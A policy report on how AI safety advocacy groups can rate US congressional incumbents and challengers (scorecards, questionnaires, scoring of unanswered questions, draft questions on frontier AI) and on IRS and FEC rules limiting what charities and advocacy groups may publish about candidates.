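A member can oppose data centers for reasons such as electricity bills, water use and tax breaks without having any view on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Data centers are still a tempting subject for a scorecard because members have taken clear positions on them. Bailey and Torres (2026), in *This Election Season, Data Centers Broke the Party Script*, concluded from the 2026 races for governor that AI and the infrastructure behind it were becoming separate political debates.

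Polls suggest that voters also separate AI safety from data centers. In July, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. The same month, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes to data centers had become more negative and more polarized over six months. A group that used data centers as a proxy for AI safety would therefore introduce a party divide that may not exist on safety itself.

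The divide on data centers could also change quickly. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reported that Republicans were hardening their opposition after their party's Senate campaign arm reportedly warned that the issue could cost it a crucial race in Ohio. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a one-year statewide moratorium. If more Republicans follow him, the party gap will shrink even if nobody changes their mind about frontier models.

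Some groups regard limits on data centers as a safety policy because less computing power could slow AI development. Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. These groups have good reason to score data center limits, but they should use a separate column so that readers can tell those scores from the ones for testing and incident reports.

A single scale from "pro-AI" to "anti-AI" also hides alliances that cross party lines. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. One would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to curb big technology companies and limit the pace of AI development. The other would unite pragmatists from both parties who want faster adoption and American leadership. Democrats were already arguing among themselves in January, when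 Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had accused the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission of deep ties to Big Tech.

Labels for campaign money cause similar confusion. Rouhandeh found that only two candidates, Valerie Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz, had received more than $1 million in support from "AI-skeptic" groups. Axios names Foushee as a co-chair of that same commission. Gage lists De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, among the candidates of the Public First network, which "skeptic" describes poorly because Anthropic funds it. Gage divides AI politics into six factions and argues that the usual labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", hide them.

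### What can reduce partisan capture

Separate scores are the best remedy for most groups, because they show voters where the parties agree and where they don't. But they require more evidence than an overall grade. A member with four usable statements might have a reasonable overall grade but no score on three of the five subjects. Journalists may also average the separate scores, which would bring back the problem the group was trying to avoid. The group can discourage this by displaying the safety score more prominently than the others and explaining why it doesn't publish a total.

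A panel with equal numbers from each party could approve the rubric before anyone applies it. Such panels can agree. In 2024 the House's AI task force, with 12 members from each party, endorsed 85 recommendations. But a panel that needs consensus will tend to drop divisive items, including preemption, and keep bills that nearly everyone supports. The scorecard could end up full of lopsided votes like the one on the Take It Down Act. A safety group would do better to let the panel object in public than to give it a veto.

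Another option is to compare each member only with others in the same party. This removes the party gap by design, and it can help primary voters or a lobbyist looking for unusual allies. In a general election, however, it can rank candidates in the wrong order. On Newsweek's data center scale, a Republican with a 3.0 is 0.64 points warier than the party's average, while a Democrat with a 2.5 is 0.53 points keener than the Democratic average. Grading within parties would make the Republican look warier, although the Democrat is warier by half a point. Bridge Grades, which rates how collaboratively members of Congress govern, avoids this problem by comparing them with all their peers.

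Adjustments like these create false balance if the parties really differ. Suppose 80 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other support mandatory testing. A group that gave both parties the same number of good grades would have to fail some supporters of testing or pass some opponents. Voters who care about testing would then learn less from the grades than from party labels.

A group can check its rubric for bias without forcing the parties' scores to balance. It can ask whether a member of the lower-scoring party could earn the top grade while keeping the party's positions on unrelated issues. A Republican who wants outside audits of frontier models and also wants more gas power plants should be able to get an A on safety. If the group deducts points for the power plants, it has created part of the gap between the parties. If the rubric passes this test and a large gap remains, the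 group should publish the results and accept that some people will call the rating partisan.

Groups that want to avoid the accusation altogether can give awards instead of grades. *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions* (MacKenzie, 2024) announced four winners, one from each party in each chamber.

| Winner | Main work that ARI cited |
|---|---|
| Sen. Maria Cantwell, Democrat | A bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute, a government body that helps develop voluntary standards |
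| Sen. Todd Young, Republican | The same bill, and the Senate's bipartisan roadmap for AI policy |
| Rep. Michael McCaul, Republican | A bill to let the government control exports of advanced AI systems |
| Rep. Don Beyer, Democrat | A bill on monitoring and managing AI security and safety incidents |

ARI gave specific reasons for each choice, so readers can judge whether the work deserved an award. Some of the work it cited had less to do with safety, such as Cantwell's bill on AI training for small businesses and McCaul's on computing resources for researchers. This fits ARI's wish to promote AI as well as regulate it, but a group that wanted a pause in development would probably have picked different winners.

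Awards are easy to give and make few enemies because no office has to fight a bad label, although some may lobby for a prize. They also give public credit to Republicans and Democrats who work together, which matters to ARI because its president, Brad Carson, argues that new safeguards will need bipartisan support to pass. But an even split among four winners is no evidence about the other 531 seats, because ARI could have found two deserving members in each party even if one party supported safeguards far more than the other.

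Awards also don't help most voters, since very few live in a winner's state or district. Those who do still can't compare the winner with an opponent, because ARI honoured work that only a sitting member of Congress can do.

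## Rating challengers by their websites and answers

Challengers have no record of votes or bills in Congress, but nearly every serious campaign has a website. In late August 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, checked 30 candidates' websites for statements about AI. The list covered both presidential tickets and 26 Senate candidates in battleground states or open races. Only five of the 26 were senators defending their seats, so a scorecard of Senate votes would have left out most of the field.

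### Traffic lights for 30 candidates

The Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024) rated candidates by what their websites said about AI. A candidate got a red light if the website didn't mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific proposal, and green if it made at least one specific proposal. The report found a clear position on AI policy on only 4 of the 30 websites, and no mention of AI on most of them. That implies at least 16 red lights and at most 10 yellow ones.

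The lights showed how prominently a candidate addressed AI, regardless of the candidate's position. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and a candidate who copied that promise onto a website would have qualified for a green light, as would one who promised to ban superintelligence. The Center stated that it neither approved nor disapproved of anyone's position, but most people take a green light as approval. Plain labels such as "no mention" and "specific proposal" would have avoided the confusion.

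There is still a good case for the design because it treats incumbents and challengers alike, takes no side, and lets any reader check a result in minutes. A campaign could turn a red light green by adding a paragraph to its website, which is what the Center wanted. It urged campaigns to publish their positions and encouraged voters in races with a red light to call or email the candidate.

Checking whether a candidate's website mentions AI has become less useful as more candidates talk about it. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported that a growing number of Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. If 27 of 30 websites mention AI, only three candidates get a red light for leaving it out, and voters still don't know what AI policies the other 27 want.

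The Center soon began asking candidates questions. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed two candidates based on a pilot questionnaire: Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for an open Senate seat in Utah. Kean had called for minimum cybersecurity standards to protect companies from Chinese attacks. Gleich had promised vigorous oversight of AI development. Neither position shows whether the candidate would let the government block a dangerous model. The announcement also omitted how many campaigns the Center had asked, so readers couldn't tell whether it had picked Kean and Gleich from many respondents or whether only those two had replied.

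### When voters do the grading

The Center for Humane Technology's 2026 guide gives voters five questions to ask candidates and leaves voters to grade the answers. The questions cover regulation, jobs, children's use of chatbots, companies' accountability for harm, and communities' say over AI. The regulation question comes closest to frontier AI. Its premise is that AI is "not being regulated in a meaningful way", which a candidate who trusts existing agencies would dispute.

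A candidate who knows the risks well but prefers industry-led standards would be hard to grade. Red seems wrong because the candidate isn't dismissing the problem, but the guide reserves green for candidates who put the public interest first.

Vague answers are harder to grade. Suppose a candidate replies, "We need strong guardrails, and I'll work with anyone to get them." A voter who likes the candidate may grade that green, while one who doesn't may grade it yellow. A group that collected these grades would partly be measuring the candidate's popularity. It should instead ask volunteers to write down or record the candidate's exact words, and have two people grade them without knowing who spoke.

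Few voters will get to ask a candidate for Congress five questions. The guide directs them to a separate website, ontheballot.ai, for congressional candidates' positions, so many would rely on that site's research. People who know little about politics are the least likely to use voter guides, according to Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The paper also cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat.

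A candidate's staff could also learn most of a green answer in an hour from a published campaign guide. Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* page presents the questions for voters alongside a guide for campaigns, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*. The campaign guide suggests phrases for talking to voters and lists solutions, including mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

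This is reasonable if the group wants more candidates to adopt those policies. The group is a charity that doesn't support or oppose candidates, according to Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide*. A candidate who hears the same question in ten towns has a reason to develop a position. But the better the campaign guide works, the less a green answer shows about what a candidate believed before reading it.

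### Who answers questionnaires

A written questionnaire gives every candidate the same questions and records their exact words. Some groups print the replies without grading them. For the 2026 race to represent Washington, DC in the House, AARP's *2026 Delegate to the US House of Representatives Candidates* allows each candidate 500 characters per answer and prints the replies side by side. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, asked how they would protect Social Security. The Democrat and the Republican both promised to protect benefits and opposed raising the retirement age, but the Democrat wanted to lift the cap on payroll taxes and the Republican wanted reforms without tax increases. Voters learned of this difference only because both candidates chose to bring up taxes. If a question about AI safety were as open, both candidates could easily just promise to keep Americans safe.

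Most candidates don't reply when asked to describe their priorities. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, invites candidates to describe themselves and their priorities. In 2024, 5,414 of the 28,246 candidates in its usual coverage (19.2 percent) did so. A pilot for local candidates outside that coverage got 1,127 replies from 68,921 people, less than 2 percent.

Among respondents in Ballotpedia's usual coverage whose races had a result, only about one in five won (1,068 of 5,072). Incumbents made up 7.4 percent of all respondents, including those in the pilot. These figures don't mean that answering loses votes. A survey gives a little-known candidate free publicity, while a favourite gains little from answering and may give an opponent something to quote.

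Ballotpedia's survey avoids simple issue questions, so a survey that demands firm positions might get even fewer replies. Vote Smart's Political Courage Test does ask about issues, and its response rate has fallen far since the 1990s. Public First Action's questionnaire may get more replies because the group is tied to three PACs, according to Axios, but those ties also make the replies harder to trust.

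Low response rates can badly distort a survey's results. Suppose candidates are evenly split on mandatory testing, but 30 percent of supporters reply and only 10 percent of opponents do. The overall response rate is 20 percent, close to Ballotpedia's, and three-quarters of the replies favour testing. A group that announced "75 percent of candidates support testing" would overstate support by 25 percentage points, even if every reply was honest.

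Well-known politicians with large staffs also stay silent. When Axios asked possible contenders for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination about pausing data center construction, about half didn't respond. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found only two, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who had expressed any support for a pause. Some of the others may oppose a pause, and some may be waiting to see what position their party takes.

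### Three ways to score silence

Raters may find little evidence of a candidate's position, as the Republican primary for the Senate in Texas shows. The Texas Tribune (2026) asked John Cornyn, Wesley Hunt and Ken Paxton whether the federal government should preempt state regulation of AI. None of them answered, even after repeated follow-ups, so the newsroom searched their records. Cornyn was one of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium, but he had said only that he doubted it would survive the Senate's budget rules. Reporters found no public comments on the question from Hunt or Paxton, although Paxton had investigated chatbot companies as attorney general.

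The reporters were right to leave the question open for all three. Hunt's vote for the budget bill was no better evidence of his view on preemption than Marjorie Taylor Greene's vote was of hers. After Paxton won the nomination, the Texas Tribune's general-election quiz, *2026 U.S. Senate race*, again used the newsroom's reporting to match voters with him or his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. Democrats won the seat, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

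Community Impact (2026), a Texas local news company, took the opposite approach in the Democratic primary. It gave candidates more than three weeks to complete a questionnaire, contacted their campaigns several times, and printed that those who still hadn't finished had not responded. It wanted candidates to define their own positions. This protects them from a wrong guess about their views, but it lets a candidate with an unpopular record keep that record out of the guide.

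A group that publishes scores has to make the same choice in numbers. Suppose it asks three candidates four questions and gives 100 points for full support of its position, 50 for partial support and 0 for opposition. To estimate scores for skipped questions, researchers look at each candidate's record and assign 40 points to each question Moss skipped and 80 to each one Nair skipped.

| Candidate | Answers | Silence as zero | Silence left out | Silence estimated |
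|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 100, 50, 50, 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Moss | 100, 100, none, none | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Nair | none | 0 | No score | 80 |

Each method puts a different candidate first. Counting missing answers as zero gives candidates a strong reason to reply, but at Ballotpedia's response rate it would fail four out of five candidates, including some of the group's natural allies. Leaving missing answers out of the score rewards candidates like Moss, who answer only the easy questions. Estimating the missing answers uses the most information but depends on the researchers' judgement.

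The group can work out how much the silence matters before it chooses. If a candidate answered a share a of the questions, with an average score of m, the full score must lie between

a × m and a × m + (1 − a) × 100.

That puts Moss between 50 and 100 and Nair anywhere from 0 to 100. Research narrows these ranges. If the evidence places each of Moss's missing answers between 20 and 60, Moss's total lies between 60 and 80. If it places each of Nair's between 60 and 100, Nair's total lies in that range too. Lind's 62.5 falls inside both ranges, so the group has no sound basis for ranking the three.

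A group rating challengers should print "no answer" for each skipped question, show any evidence from the record beside it, and leave out the total if most answers are missing. It should also confirm that the campaign received the questions. Three weeks and several reminders, as in Community Impact's survey, is a fair minimum for a campaign with two employees.

### State votes, jobs, donors and interviews

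Many challengers for Congress have held another office. Micah Lasher, a New York state legislator who beat fellow legislator Alex Bores in a Democratic House primary, had cosponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Cosponsorship is better evidence than a paragraph on a website because Lasher attached his name to a specific text before the campaign was decided.

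A group should check state voting records, like federal ones, for lopsided tallies and for relevance to frontier models. A state legislator may also support a state law because Congress has failed to act, then vote in Congress to replace it with a federal one. If a candidate's state legislature never voted on a serious AI bill, the candidate has had no chance to build a record, so a group shouldn't mark them down for lacking one.

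Challengers who have held executive office have a different kind of record. Paxton's investigations suggest that he was willing to use consumer protection law against AI companies, but they are little evidence of whether he would require tests for dangerous capabilities. A job outside politics is even weaker evidence of a candidate's views. A former AI engineer might want strict rules after seeing how companies work, or might think outsiders exaggerate the danger. A guide can list the job as background without giving points for it.

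Records of political spending and donations cover challengers too, but they are weak evidence of a candidate's views on AI. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a database of spending by AI industry PACs and donations from employees of major AI companies, updated from federal records every six hours. Candidates don't control what outside groups spend on them. Rouhandeh found that "AI booster" groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million of support, which Rouhandeh attributed to the industry's desperation to keep allies rather than to her being an outstanding champion of AI. Direct donations are slightly better evidence because a candidate can return them, but an employee may give for reasons unrelated to AI.

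Interviews can reveal much more because the interviewer can follow up on a vague answer. One advocacy group, Regulating AI, launched a 20-episode interview series with 2026 candidates (Chowdhury, 2026, *'AI on the Ballot' series aims to spotlight candidates' views*). But candidates can decline an interview, just as they can leave a questionnaire unanswered.

Candidates' statements also need careful reading. In Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, described a faith leader who told her that AI felt like an existential threat. A search for "existential threat" would turn up the phrase under McMorrow's name, although she was repeating someone else's words. Her published plan to make companies pay for job losses caused by AI is firmer evidence of her own position, but it deals with jobs rather than catastrophe.

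### Putting challengers and incumbents on one scale

It is fairest to start by sending incumbents and challengers the same questions. For each question, a guide can then show the candidate's position and, separately, how strong the evidence is. Two labels from other ratings keep readers from mistaking a candidate's answer for a record. Business Insider's *Here's how candidates in some of November's toughest Senate races match up*, an older report card on technology policies, gave an "incomplete" in any category where a candidate had no record. The National Rifle Association's political arm marks a challenger's A as "AQ" if the grade is based only on a questionnaire.

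If a group wants numbers, it can treat each piece of evidence as an imperfect measurement of how the candidate would act in Congress. It assigns each piece a typical error, σ, and gives more weight to those with smaller errors. If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the combined score is

1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Suppose the typical error is 20 points for a contested vote in Congress, 25 for one in a state legislature, 30 for a cosponsored bill and 40 for a questionnaire. If the evidence for each of three candidates pointed to a score of 80, their ratings would look like this.

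| Candidate | Evidence | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Two contested votes, one cosponsored bill | 80 | 13 |
| State legislator | One contested state vote, one questionnaire | 80 | 21 |
| First-time candidate | One questionnaire | 80 | 40 |

If the incumbent had scored 60, the first-time candidate would appear 20 points ahead. But the standard error of that gap is about 42 points, so the guide should call the comparison uncertain. It shouldn't cap challengers at a B to reflect the uncertainty, because that would favour incumbents merely for having had the chance to vote.

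The error sizes in this example are guesses. A group could measure them by keeping every questionnaire and later checking how often the winners voted as their answers implied. Until then, labels like "answers only" and "voting record" are safer than decimals. A website and a questionnaire should usually count as one piece of evidence, since the same staff probably wrote both.

### Three questions on frontier AI

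General questions about AI safety will not show how candidates differ. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Few candidates would choose to disagree with that many voters. By September 2026, even OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, IAPP reported.

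Other questions can be specific without addressing AI safety policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Questions you should ask your candidates about GenAI* deals mostly with campaigns' own use of AI, such as how they will prevent deceptive content. A candidate could use AI responsibly in a campaign and still oppose every rule for frontier developers.

A safety group could start with these three questions, each with a choice of yes, no or undecided and 500 characters for an explanation.

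"Should the federal government have the power to block the release of an AI model if tests show that it could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon?"

The words "power to block" separate candidates who want binding rules from those who want voluntary tests. The question names a danger so that candidates can't answer with remarks about jobs or chatbots. It doesn't specify which agency would decide, because some candidates who support binding tests don't want a new regulator. It also omits a compute threshold, because one could be out of date before the winner's term ends.

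"Would you vote for a bill that stops states from enforcing safety rules on developers of the most capable AI models but does not require federal safety testing of those models?"

Asking only whether candidates support preemption would mix people who want weak rules with people who would accept a strong federal law in place of state ones. When The Texas Tribune (2026) asked the Democrats running for Senate about preemption, Jasmine Crockett began by saying that AI clearly needs to be regulated. An answer that stopped there would fit either group. The draft question avoids this ambiguity by specifying what the bill lacks, and with the words "would you vote", candidates are asked what they would do instead of what they think. The safety group's preferred answer is no, which helps to catch campaigns that tick yes to everything.

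"If independent auditors find that a company cannot reliably shut down an AI system it is developing, should the law require the company to stop development until it fixes the problem, even if foreign competitors continue?"

Candidates can easily support an off switch when it has no downside, so this question includes the downside that most worries candidates focused on competition with China. It also gives the decision to auditors so that a company can't simply declare its own system safe. A candidate could answer yes to this question and still oppose a general pause, so a group that wants a pause should ask directly whether Congress should prohibit the training of more powerful models now.

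The group should show "undecided" as its own answer, not as half support, and shouldn't advertise a yes as a signed promise. US law also restricts how charities may word and present such questions, so a charity may need to change the drafts. Before sending the questions out, the group could try them on 30 former congressional staffers, half from each party. If 27 of them give the same answer to a question, it probably won't distinguish between candidates either, and the group should rewrite it.

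## What US law lets charities and political groups publish

A group's tax status determines whether it can grade candidates or ask them for pledges. If a charity sent three questions about frontier AI to every Senate candidate and published the answers before the election, it could lose its tax exemption. An advocacy group could publish the same answers, grade them and endorse candidates.

Two federal agencies enforce the main rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether a group keeps its tax exemption, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates spending on elections for Congress and the presidency. A group that rates candidates for state office also has to check state election law.

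### Three kinds of organisation

Charities come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but charities may not support or oppose any candidate. This ban is called the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator in 1954. Charities may still take positions on policy and do a limited amount of lobbying.

Section 501(c)(4) covers advocacy groups, whose donors get no tax deduction. These groups may campaign for candidates as long as that isn't their main activity. They pay tax on their political spending or their net investment income, whichever is smaller, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). A group that spends $200,000 on a campaign and earns $3,000 from investments is taxed on only $3,000. These groups must describe their political activity in a public annual return, but usually don't have to name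 their donors.

Political committees, including super PACs, exist to influence elections. They have the most freedom in what they publish about candidates, but they must disclose their donors.

| Activity | Charity | 501(c)(4) group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish neutral voting records on many subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grade candidates on AI before an election | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask candidates to sign a pledge | No | Yes | Yes |
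| Endorse candidates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinate its public advertising with a federal campaign | No | No | No |

### Voting records and questionnaires

In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978), the agency applied the ban to four invented charities.

- Charity A published the voting records of every member of Congress each year. It covered a wide range of subjects and gave no sign of approval or disapproval. The IRS allowed this.
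- Charity B asked every candidate for governor of one state for brief statements on many issues, chosen only for their importance to voters as a whole. It published all the replies without showing a preference. The IRS allowed this too.
- Charity C sent out a similar questionnaire, but some of its questions were biased. The IRS ruled that it had intervened in the campaign.
- Charity D worked on land conservation. It listed incumbents' votes on that subject and distributed the list widely during a campaign. The IRS ruled that this was also intervention, because the focus on one subject showed that the purpose wasn't nonpartisan voter education.

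Charity D most resembles an AI safety group, and it broke the rules even though its list was factual and endorsed nobody. Removing the letter grades from an AI scorecard therefore wouldn't make it safe to distribute in October. Adding other subjects could help, but a guide that covered eight votes on AI and two on farming would still be a guide about AI.

Other charities could easily repeat Charity C's mistake. In its online course *Political Campaigns and Charities*, the IRS advises charities to avoid suggesting a preferred answer, to question all candidates for an office, and to publish every reply without comparing it to the charity's own positions. A question about blocking state safety rules "without any federal testing" would probably be too slanted for a charity, though an advocacy group could use it.

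The IRS later allowed a charity to publish a voting record that took sides. In *Rev. Rul. 80-282* (1980), the charity planned to report how every member of Congress had voted on selected issues and whether each vote matched its own position. The IRS acknowledged that this wasn't neutral, but the charity would send the report only to its usual few thousand readers nationwide, generally after Congress had adjourned. It would not target areas with elections, identify members running for reelection or compare incumbents with challengers. It would also warn readers that a few votes couldn't reflect members' subcommittee work or help for constituents.

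An AI safety charity can't be sure of the same treatment. That newsletter normally covered a broad range of issues and reached a few thousand people, while a popular website can reach far more. The newsletter also didn't give candidates an overall grade, and the IRS course tells charities not to rate candidates, "no matter how objective such rating may be".

### An October scorecard and a February one

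Suppose a charity called Fenwick gives every member of Congress a letter grade based on ten AI votes and bills. In October 2026, it advertises the grades in close races and urges people to read them before voting. In February 2027, it sends an updated version to its usual subscribers. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) lists seven factors that help determine whether a message is campaign intervention.

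| Factor | October 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify candidates? | Yes | Some members may already be running again |
| Does it approve or disapprove of their positions? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it close to an election? | Yes | Usually not |
| Does it mention voting or an election? | Yes | No |
| Does the issue divide the candidates? | In some races | Probably not yet |
| Is it part of a regular series unrelated to elections? | No | Yes, if Fenwick keeps to a yearly schedule |
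| Is it tied to an event other than an election? | No | Yes, the end of a Congress |

The October scorecard would almost certainly break the rules, since Charity D's milder one did. The February version is much safer, but its grades are still a problem. Fenwick could replace them with a table of votes and adopt the other precautions from the 1980 ruling. It should also consider the timing, because a scorecard in February 2028 would come out shortly before the first congressional primaries.

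The IRS treats websites like print, so if Fenwick promotes its February page again in October, it can't rely on the original date. A charity is also responsible for the links it chooses, even to sites it doesn't control, so it should be careful about linking to an advocacy group's grades and keep checking what appears on linked pages.

Fenwick can still campaign on AI policy in October. In one of the IRS's examples, a university runs an advert shortly before a primary, criticising a senator's record on education and asking readers to tell the senator to support a bill. The IRS allowed this because the Senate was about to vote on the bill, the advert didn't mention the election, and education hadn't become an issue between the candidates. In another example, a charity runs an advert before an election asking listeners to tell the governor what they think about underfunded schools. The IRS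 counted this as campaign intervention because no vote was coming up and the governor's opponent had made school funding a campaign issue.

AI was an issue in many 2026 races, so Fenwick would have trouble relying on the university's example in those races. Leaving out candidates' names might not help either. The IRS also found that a charity had intervened in a campaign when its director called for new mass transit and then urged people to vote in the state senate election, without naming a candidate, because the candidates disagreed on transit.

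### What the IRS has ruled about pledges

Charities can't ask candidates to sign a pledge, even an uncontroversial one. In *Rev. Rul. 76-456* (1976), the IRS allowed a charity to publicise a code of fair campaign practices it had written, and to teach people about it, because the charity didn't ask candidates to sign. The IRS explained that asking for signatures would be intervention, since publishing the names of those who signed or refused could influence voters.

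A promise to vote for an AI law is more likely to influence voters than a promise to campaign fairly. Bolder Advocacy, which advises nonprofits on advocacy rules, tells charities in its *Election Checklist for 501(c)(3) Public Charities* not to ask candidates for pledges on any issue. Asking candidates at a debate whether they agree with the charity's programme doesn't avoid the problem, because the IRS lists this among the signs of campaign intervention.

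A charity can publish research that informs a pledge's policies. It can also ask sitting legislators to cosponsor a bill, which counts as lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group can ask candidates to sign, publish who signed and who refused, and tell voters which candidates it prefers. The American Cancer Society divides the work this way, leaving pledges to its advocacy affiliate, ACS CAN. A pledge like the AI Pact therefore needs a sponsor that isn't a charity. If a charity has a sister advocacy group, it must not pay for that group's work on candidates, so the two need separate accounts and records of staff time.

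### Federal election rules for scorecards and guides

A 501(c)(4) group also has to follow the FEC's rules, which allow corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, to publish the voting records of members of Congress (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The cost doesn't count as campaign spending if the publication avoids express advocacy (telling people to elect or defeat a candidate) and the group doesn't coordinate its content or distribution with candidates or parties.

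Voter guides can qualify in either of two ways. The simpler way is to avoid express advocacy and prepare the guide without cooperating with candidates. The other way also requires giving each candidate an equal chance to respond and similar space and prominence, and it prohibits scores or other material that carry an electioneering message. A group only has to meet one set of conditions, so a 501(c)(4) group can grade candidates under the first.

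Layout can matter as much as wording. The FEC reviewed four environmental voter guides from the 2004 presidential race and objected to one. The Center for Effective Government thought that guide's check boxes had probably made the difference, since the other three had none. One of the accepted guides even praised John Kerry's environmental record and criticised George W. Bush's.

Today a 501(c)(4) group may tell people how to vote, as long as it acts independently of the campaigns and reports the spending where required. Its scorecard may therefore say "Vote for the A candidates on Tuesday", but the scorecard then loses the exception for voter guides. The group can also endorse candidates, and the cost of announcing an endorsement doesn't count as campaign spending if the group sends a cheap press release to its usual media contacts without coordinating with the candidate.

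### When contact with a campaign becomes coordination

Coordination is a more serious problem, because coordinated spending counts as a contribution to the candidate, and corporations can't contribute to federal campaigns. Under the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, a communication is coordinated if someone other than the campaign pays for it, its content is of a listed kind, and the group and campaign had a listed kind of contact.

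A mailed scorecard meets the content part of the test if it names a House or Senate candidate and goes to people in that candidate's district or state in the 90 days before the election. For the 2026 general election, that period began on August 5. Primaries have their own 90-day periods, and express advocacy can meet the content part at any time. The test generally doesn't cover a group's unpaid posts on its own website, but it can cover paid online adverts.

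The listed kinds of contact include producing a scorecard at a candidate's request and letting a campaign help decide the scorecard's content, audience or timing. Sharing a consultant can count if the consultant worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and uses or passes on important information about the campaign's plans. Contact can count even if the campaign and the group have no formal agreement.

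Ordinary questionnaires are fairly safe. The FEC has an exception for candidates' answers about their positions on legislation and policy, but it doesn't cover discussion of a campaign's plans or needs. For example, it covers an answer to "Would you support mandatory testing?" but not to "Which voters should hear about your answer?"

The same distinction applies to meetings. Suppose a candidate tells a safety group that she supports outside audits, and her campaign manager adds that the campaign can't afford to mail suburban parents in October. The candidate's remark is an answer about policy. But if the group then mails its scorecard to those parents, the manager's remark could make that mailing an illegal contribution.

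This complicates sending lawmakers their draft grades. The group has to decide the grade itself, and it shouldn't discuss with them when or where it will distribute the scorecard. It's also safer to send the drafts well before an election. A group that also spends money on campaigns should have a written firewall policy that keeps campaign information away from the staff who prepare the scorecard.

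Charities have to be even more careful. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Candidate Education* advises a charity to give candidates only information that the charity already has and would give to any other candidate who asked. Writing a new briefing on AI risk for one campaign could count as supporting that campaign.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The biggest attempt to change the charity rules was a July 2025 agreement by the IRS to settle a lawsuit by two churches and two religious groups. Leddy (2026) explains in *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case* that the settlement would have exempted from the ban what a house of worship says to its own congregation about elections, viewed through religious faith. A federal judge rejected the settlement on March 31, 2026 because the court lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. Both sides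 appealed. The appeals court had not ruled by October 1, according to Brumley (2026) in *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*.

Even if the settlement took effect, it would not help a secular AI safety charity. In July 2026, the IRS still listed its rulings from 1976, 1978, 1980 and 2007 as published guidance.

Enforcement is weak, however. The IRS course describes examinations that began in 2004, in which the agency responded to most of the violations it found with a warning. In October 2026, Hamill wrote in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS was not litigating cases under the ban. But the agency still acts in some cases. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025) revoked a charity's exemption over election mailings, a survey and spending that included money for its president's own campaign.

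A charity can also owe a tax of 10 percent of what it spent on the campaign activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*. If it doesn't promptly recover the money and put safeguards in place, it owes a further 100 percent. An October scorecard that cost $50,000 could therefore lead to $55,000 in tax. Fenwick would be unwise to rely on lax enforcement, because a later administration could be stricter and people angered by its ratings might file complaints.

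On May 1, 2025, the FEC fell below the four commissioners it needs for major decisions. A year later it still couldn't investigate violations, issue fines or give formal legal guidance, as NOTUS reported in *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), so a group unsure whether its scorecard was legal couldn't get an official opinion. The law remained in force, though, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC can enforce it once it has enough members again. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime.

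On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court also struck down limits on how much political parties could spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not change the coordination rules for advocacy groups or super PACs.

### How Britain differs

Charities in England and Wales may also campaign on policy but not for or against a party or candidate. For other groups, Britain relies much more on spending limits. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, campaign spending can count towards those limits if people could reasonably see it as intended to influence votes for parties or for candidates who hold particular opinions. Spending on a published list of candidates who support an AI pledge could meet that test even if the group endorses no one.

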